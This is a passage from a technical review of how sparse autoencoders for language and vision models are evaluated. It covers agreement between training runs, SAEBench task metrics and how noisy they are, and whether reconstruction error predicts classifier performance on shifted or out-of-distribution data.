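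This method also works poorly for rare concepts. A concept that appears on one token in 100,000 would appear on only two or three of the 247,000 tokens, too few for the regression to learn its direction. The linear part therefore mostly reflects missing features that are common, or many rarer ones that happen to share directions. It estimates how much variance is missing, not the number of missing concepts.

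A new corpus needs a new regression, fitted on many more tokens than an activation has coordinates. Engels and colleagues fitted theirs on 150,000 activations, each with fewer than 5,000 coordinates. If the linear part of the SAE's error is much larger on the new corpus than on the reference text, the SAE probably lacks directions that are common in the new corpus. If only the nonlinear part grows, a wider SAE of the same kind may not help much.

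The reconstruction error on individual tokens can also help build a concept list. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small SAE, which takes less compute to train, can locate passages that a larger one is likely to reconstruct badly. Reading those passages may reveal concepts missing from the list.

### Two training runs can cover different concepts

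All these methods examine one trained SAE, and a second training run might have given a different answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared.

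Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. On Pythia 160M, one run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent's explanation predicted its activations well, but its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words. Someone checking a list of legal concepts would find this one in the first SAE but might not find it in the second. Across nine runs on that model, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

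Latent sharing fell as the SAEs got wider and rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully decomposes the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of the model's features.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such low agreement is not inevitable. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They also used synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, where the SAE's width and number of active latents matched the data. There, TopK recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

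The 0.80 is the average similarity of matched pairs, while the 30% is the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two aren't directly comparable. If 30% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.65, the average would be 0.74, but only 30% would pass a threshold of 0.7. An average of 0.80 does guarantee that at least a third of pairs pass, because with fewer the average would be below 0.80 even if those that passed were perfectly similar. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match, so an SAE with an average of 0.80 could still have a low share of matches by their definition.

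Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two runs must learn the same dictionary. The main ones are that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, that no two sparse codes produce the same activation, and that the data contain enough different combinations of latents. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. But the result suggests that better design and training can raise agreement between runs.

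More training data also helps, but in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, most latents still had no strict match between runs at 50 million tokens. Tests of single latents against known concepts gave broadly similar accuracy at every amount of data. So the share of a short list of concepts that an SAE covers can be stable even though most of the latents behind it have no strict match, which makes a coverage percentage more dependable than a claim about one particular latent. This stability may not extend to rare concepts, since such tests mostly use properties that are common in the data. Ghosh and colleagues also cite work suggesting that the latents that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that do recur, so two runs may describe the same region of the activations with different sets of directions.

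Agreement over the whole dictionary can be misleading for a specialised corpus, because most latents may never activate on it. Matching only the latents that are active on the corpus is more informative, as is repeating the concept test on every available training run. Most public collections offer only one run of each SAE, so a researcher can report that a latent exists in the released SAE, but a missing latent may be due to the random initialisation rather than a limit on what an SAE of that size could learn.

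## Whether the metrics predict performance on tasks and new data

Researchers usually want an SAE for a task such as detecting a property of a text or changing one aspect of a model's behaviour. A latent can match a concept on a coverage test and still work poorly for either task. Several groups have therefore tested SAEs on tasks directly, which lets researchers check whether SAEs with lower error at a given L0 are also more useful.

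### The tasks in SAEBench

The standard collection of such tests is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Its 2025 version covers seven SAE designs at three widths and six levels of sparsity, on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Besides the usual reconstruction metrics, it includes these tests:

| Test | Procedure | Sign of a good SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a property, such as a person's profession, on a few latents | High accuracy with few latents |
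| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a latent, then predict from the description where it activates | Accurate predictions |
| Feature absorption | Find words on which a general latent fails because a more specific one has taken over | Few such words |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on biased data, then delete the latents tied to the bias | The bias disappears |
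| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents tied to one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |
| RAVEL | Change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan | The model still says that Parisians speak French |
| Unlearning | Suppress latents tied to dangerous biology | The model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |

SCR and TPP need a little more explanation, because their reliability is in dispute. For SCR, the training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier for profession also learns to use gender. The evaluator deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

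$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy on the balanced data before and after the deletion, and the ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If deletion raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ideal is 0.90, SCR is 0.5. TPP is the difference between two drops in accuracy. If deleting the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and that of the classifiers for other professions by 0.05 on average, TPP is 0.15.

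With feature absorption, a worse dictionary scores better on the standard metrics. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent off. L0 falls and the reconstruction is just as good, but the general latent now has an exception that its label doesn't indicate.

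Absorption can also make a latent less reliable on new data. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that activates on 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. If the missed words make up 40% of the S-words in a specialised corpus, the latent detects only 60% of the S-words there, even though L0 and reconstruction error could stay the same.

### Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse and score better

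Matryoshka SAEs show the clearest disagreement between reconstruction and task performance in SAEBench. For L0 values between 20 and 200, Karvonen and colleagues found that these SAEs did best on TPP, SCR, RAVEL and absorption, and close to best on sparse probing, but reconstructed slightly less well than other designs at the same L0. The differences were largest at 65,000 latents and may disappear in small SAEs.

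The design of Matryoshka SAEs probably explains their result on absorption. Their early latents have to reconstruct activations without the later ones, so a specific later latent can't make up for the cases a general early latent misses. Wider Matryoshka SAEs mostly held steady or improved on absorption and SCR, while wider SAEs of the other designs scored worse.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared SAE designs intended mainly to improve reconstruction, including TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. Their task scores often did not differ clearly. This may mean that the gains in reconstruction had no practical value, or that the tests were too noisy to detect it.

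In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved how they trained these SAEs, the ReLU design had the most absorption. The researchers believe the large number of dead latents caused the earlier result.

### How noisy the task metrics are

Chanin, who worked on SAEBench, later audited its general quality metrics. He left out unlearning, which requires a chat model, and absorption, which tests for one type of failure. He added a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

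He first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation in the score must come from the test. From this variation he calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
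| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP in this setting, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself, so a second SAE would have to score nearly twice as high before a single run could show that it was better.

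Chanin then used SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, to check whether SAEs with higher task scores had learned better latents. He built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR and applied them to 35 SAEs. RAVEL and automated interpretability need a real language model or real text, so he couldn't test them this way. He compared the measures using rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the SAEs in the same order and −1 if in opposite orders.

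Sparse probing predicted MCC, the score for correct directions, reasonably well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of property the classifier had to detect. On the easiest properties, though, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, so accuracy couldn't identify the best one, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03 at its standard setting of ten deleted latents. The correlation was higher (0.42) on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, where a valid metric should show no relation. SCR's correlation was 0.65 at the same setting, but it ranked an SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, SCR's correlation fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

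In the third test, Chanin measured SAEs for Gemma 2 2B throughout training, assuming that scores on a good metric should improve as the SAEs learn. With 500 latents deleted, both TPP and SCR scores got worse over training. SCR scores also declined at the metric's standard setting for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using TPP and SCR.

He also tested whether the metrics could distinguish similar SAEs, which researchers need when choosing between settings. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Of 34 metrics, only seven showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the variation between training runs and checkpoints. Four of the seven were reconstruction metrics. The other three were the RAVEL score and the larger version of sparse probing with one latent and with five. On SCR with ten latents deleted,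 a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

No task metric separated the SAEs as cleanly as MSE did, so noise could have hidden small benefits from better reconstruction. SAEBench's failure to distinguish TopK from JumpReLU or gated SAEs is therefore only weak evidence that better reconstruction is useless.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is also weaker, since two of the four tests they scored best on were TPP and SCR. The other two, RAVEL and absorption, still support them, but the two runs on SynthSAEBench gave conflicting results on whether these SAEs learn better latents.

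### A precise metric can still measure the wrong thing

A metric is precise if repeated measurements agree, and valid if a better score means a better SAE for the purpose at hand. MSE is very precise because it averages over many tokens and doesn't require training a classifier or selecting latents. It also has an advantage in Chanin's third test, because SAE training minimises MSE directly, so it is almost certain to improve.

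Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would also be consistent between seeds and could separate SAEs well. A metric's validity therefore needs separate evidence, which is mixed for MSE. In the synthetic experiment with 50 features, for example, the SAE with the wrong latents had the lower MSE.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, gives one reason why MSE is not enough to predict task performance. For example, activations might vary in two perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 10, where one direction shows the language of the text and the other shows whether it is a question. An SAE that captures only the language direction has the same MSE (10), variance explained (0.5) and L0 (1) as an SAE that captures only the question direction, but a classifier for questions can work only on the second SAE's reconstructions.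 Deshpande proves that such pairs of SAEs, with exactly equal error and L0, exist for the linear classifiers he studies.

To measure the difference, he fits a regularised linear regression to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then compares their predictions. For a batch of *n* activations stacked as the rows of a matrix *X*, a single matrix turns any set of target values into the regression's predictions:

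$$K_X = X\left(X^{\top}X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}, \qquad \text{distortion} = \frac{\lVert K_X - K_{\hat{X}}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert K_X\rVert_F^2}$$

λ is the regularisation strength, and the double bars with subscript *F* denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because *K* doesn't depend on the targets, the distortion covers all possible targets and weights them equally.

MSE weights large directions much more heavily than distortion does. If a direction has total squared length *s* over the batch, leaving it out adds *s* to the squared error but only (*s*/(*s* + *n*λ))², an amount that never exceeds 1, to the numerator of the distortion. With *n*λ = 1, omitting a direction with *s* = 100 adds 25 times as much squared error as omitting one with *s* = 4, but only about 1.5 times as much distortion (0.98 against 0.64). Once a direction is large enough to read easily, making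 it larger hardly helps a classifier, but it keeps increasing the direction's weight in MSE.

Deshpande trained SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 small with this distortion added to the usual loss, and compared each with an ordinary SAE that had the same starting weights and data. In three pairs of runs, distortion was 10.6% to 11.4% lower in the SAE trained with the added term. Reconstruction error improved by at most 0.31% and L0 was nearly the same, so the SAEs in each pair would have scored about equally on the standard metrics.

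The new SAEs did better on some measures and worse on others, and even a metric designed around readable information did not predict these results. When Deshpande inserted the new SAEs into GPT-2, the KL divergence on ordinary web text was 1% to 3% lower than with the ordinary SAEs. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. In a separate pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, classifiers restricted to five latents also did very slightly worse with the new one.

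### Lower error on familiar text, worse detection on new text

An experiment with AI-written text seems to contradict the reconstruction metrics. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish human-written from AI-written text. It then adapted Gemma Scope SAEs to this detector on the same texts, adapted a second set to the original Gemma model, and trained a simple classifier on the latents of each set.

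The SAEs for the detector had much better reconstruction metrics. Across four layers, their FVU was 3.4% to 5.2% with an L0 of 7 to 40. The SAEs for the original model had an FVU of 11.3% to 15.5% with an L0 of 49 to 74. The next table gives F1 scores, in percent, on familiar text and three collections of unfamiliar text.

| Test text | Fine-tuned detector | Latents of SAEs for the detector | Latents of SAEs for the original model |
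|---|---|---|---|
| COLING, familiar | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.6 |
| COLING, first new set | 86.8 | 86.6 | 93.5 |
| COLING, second new set | 75.2 | 76.1 | 92.2 |
| RAID | 89.3 | 92.5 | 91.8 |

On familiar text, the SAEs with lower error also gave the better classifier. On both new COLING sets, the SAEs with higher error gave the better classifier, by 16 points on the second set. The RAID result is less clear, because the SAEs for the detector were slightly ahead on F1 but behind on AUC (91.7 against 95.3), which measures how well a classifier ranks texts across all thresholds.

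Dugan and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction metrics can fail to correlate with usefulness. But the two sets of SAEs reconstruct different models, which makes the comparison less direct. Fine-tuning a model for a single yes-or-no decision probably makes its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct. The classifier on the detector's SAEs scores almost the same as the detector on all three COLING sets, including where the detector does badly. The SAEs accurately reconstructed a model that had generalised poorly, and no reconstruction metric could have detected that poor generalisation.

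The table shows the risk of choosing a model and its SAE together by FVU. The researchers measured FVU on validation text similar to the training text, and the choice looked right by every measure on that text.

The effect is smaller when the original model is kept fixed. Adapting the Gemma Scope SAEs to the detection texts raised F1 from 91.4 to 92.6 on familiar text and from 88.9 to 92.2 on the second new COLING set, but lowered it from 92.3 to 91.8 on RAID. The unadapted SAEs generalised well even though many of their most important latents responded to topic and format, such as HTML attributes and software licences, which seem like poor evidence of who wrote a text.

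### Latents that work in one domain and fail in the next

SAE latents could plausibly help a classifier generalise. A classifier trained on raw activations can use any direction that separates the training examples, including directions specific to one dataset. If an SAE has a latent for the underlying concept, a classifier that uses only that latent should work wherever the concept appears.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested this with answerability, which is whether the available information is enough to answer a question. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them, they selected the single latents that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions and compared them with a linear classifier on the raw activations.

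On SQuAD, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the linear classifier about 90%. Transfer from the later of the two layers they studied depended heavily on the new dataset:

- **Equations with a known or unknown variable:** several latents and the linear classifier did well.
- **IDK, questions similar to SQuAD's:** a few latents matched the linear classifier.
- **Questions about real and invented celebrities:** some latents did fairly well, but the linear classifier did badly.
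- **BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage:** the latents did badly.

Some failures occurred even though the dictionary contained useful latents. When Heindrich and colleagues searched on BoolQ, equations and celebrities at the earlier layer, they found latents that worked well on each dataset, but these differed from the ones they had selected using SQuAD. Combining several latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single latent on the other datasets.

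Coverage of a concept in one domain is weak evidence of coverage in another, even when the concept has the same name in both. Reconstruction metrics can't show which latents will transfer either. One SAE contained both latents that transferred and latents that didn't, and its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on a new dataset is the same whichever latent a researcher picks.

Broader comparisons of SAE latents with raw activations have mostly favoured raw activations. Chanin cites 2025 work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression when data was scarce, when labels were wrong and under covariate shift. But an earlier post by the same group found an advantage for SAEs with very small or corrupted datasets, and mixed results when the language changed, according to Heindrich and colleagues.

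Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results in 2025. *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) cites these results as showing that classifiers on SAE latents fail to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks and do worse than classifiers on raw activations.

### Masked training improves transfer without better reconstruction

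Narayanaswamy and colleagues suspect that SAEs transfer badly because they learn which features usually occur together. To counter this, they replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before the language model processed it, which changes the activations of the surrounding tokens and breaks up the usual combinations of features. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on 500 million tokens, with and without this masking, and tested classifiers on eight out-of-distribution datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

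| Measure, at an L0 of 20 | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72.2% → 71.3% | 53.5% → 53.1% |
| Absorption score (higher is better) | 86.1 → 88.5 | 90.8 → 94.6 |
| Sparse probing accuracy | 73.5% → 75.6% | 74.5% → 74.2% |
| Change in AUC on shifted data | +1.48% | +2.4% |

Someone choosing by variance explained would have rejected masking for both models. Someone choosing by sparse probing would also have rejected it for Gemma, although that difference is too small to mean much. Absorption was the only metric that moved in the same direction as performance on shifted data in both models and did not move against it elsewhere in this comparison.

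The slight drop in variance explained may come from a shift that masking itself introduces. If the evaluation text was unmasked, the masked SAEs were tested on text unlike their training data. At an L0 of 160, however, masking raised variance explained in both models.

The gains on shifted data are modest, and classifiers on raw activations still did better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also cite improvements in SCR and TPP, but these are weak evidence after Chanin's audit. The result is most useful as a counterexample because the SAEs have the same design, width and L0, so their reconstruction metrics should be most comparable.

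### Vision SAEs on sketches, paintings and difficult photographs

Image datasets make it easier to change the inputs while keeping the labels. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final outputs of three image models, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each model, they trained one linear classifier on the original output and another on the SAE's latents, then tested both on other pictures of the same kinds of object.

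Each cell gives accuracy on the original output, followed by accuracy on the latents.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs (V2) | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches (S) | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs (A) | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
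| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures (R) | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The table supports a narrower claim than Olson and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs improve generalisation. The latents did better in five of the 12 comparisons on shifted images. Averaged over the four shifted sets, they did slightly worse for all three models. For DINOv2, a loss of nine points on artistic images outweighs the gains on other images, and the validation score does not predict that loss.

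The gains that do appear don't come only from giving the classifier more inputs. When Olson and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty, accuracy returned to about the level achieved with the original output. But they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original output.

Olson and colleagues also measured reconstruction error on unfamiliar images, which few other studies combine with a test of accuracy. TopK SAEs did well on this measure, but SAE design made little difference to classification. They argued that ResNet's activations were so specific to ImageNet that reconstructing them was trivial, yet ResNet was the only model whose SAE lowered accuracy on every test set.

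This evidence about whether reconstruction error predicts accuracy under shift is indirect, because the reconstruction tests used photographs of unfamiliar objects and textures, while the classification tests used sketches, paintings and other images of familiar classes. Measuring reconstruction error and accuracy on the same images would show whether, for example, DINOv2's SAE had an unusually high error on the artistic images where its accuracy fell.

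### SAE codes as a sign of unfamiliar input

If new data change which latents activate, the code itself might reveal that an input is unfamiliar. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses SAEs in this way for two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. The method, called SAID, trains a TopK SAE on each of several layers and stores the average code for every class. For a new image, it takes the class that the classifier predicts and compares the image's code *z* with that class's average μ, then averages over the set of layers *L*:

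$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_l}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_l\rVert}$$

An image with a low score counts as out of distribution. Suppose the average code for a class is (3, 3, 0). An image with the code (4, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0.95 to this average, and one with the code (0, 2, 4) has a similarity of 0.32. Both images activate two latents, so their L0 is the same. The score can therefore detect a shift even with a TopK SAE, whose L0 is fixed.

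The paper compares SAID with seven existing methods on eight collections of images from outside ImageNet's classes, including textures, handwritten digits and medical scans. It reports AUROC, the percent chance that a random familiar image scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. It also reports how many unfamiliar images each method wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

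| Classifier | SAID: AUROC | Best other method: AUROC | SAID: missed | Best other method: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 92.4 | 89.4 | 26.4% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 89.6 | 89.3 | 30.5% | 29.3% |

SAID clearly outperforms the alternatives on the vision transformer and does about as well as the best of them on ResNet-50. Its AUROC is lowest on SSB-Hard, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's, at 72.6 on the transformer and 64.3 on ResNet-50. The paper also reports that SAID has the highest average AUROC on corrupted and restyled images of familiar classes.

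Part of the advantage comes from using several layers rather than from the SAEs. A nearest-neighbour method also improved when it was given activations from intermediate layers, and it gained more than SAID did, though SAID still had the higher final score. The codes also weren't very sparse, with 384 of 2,048 latents active in the transformer's later layers, and detection got worse when *k* was much smaller.

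SAID measures whether an image's code resembles those of familiar images, rather than how well the SAE reconstructs the image. It discards the decoder after training and never uses reconstruction error. Reconstruction error alone could easily fail to reveal a shift, as it would have for the Llama Scope SAE on Russian text.

The paper's last experiment tested whether labels for the latents still fit when the images change. A vision-language model labelled each latent from the ImageNet images that activated it most, then judged whether the labels of an image's most active latents fitted that image. The labels fitted unfamiliar images less often than familiar ones, whether the unfamiliar images showed new classes or were corrupted or restyled, and the gap was larger in later layers. This suggests that labels based on training images become less reliable when the data change, though the size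 of the gap is uncertain because each group had only 200 images and a model judged the fit.
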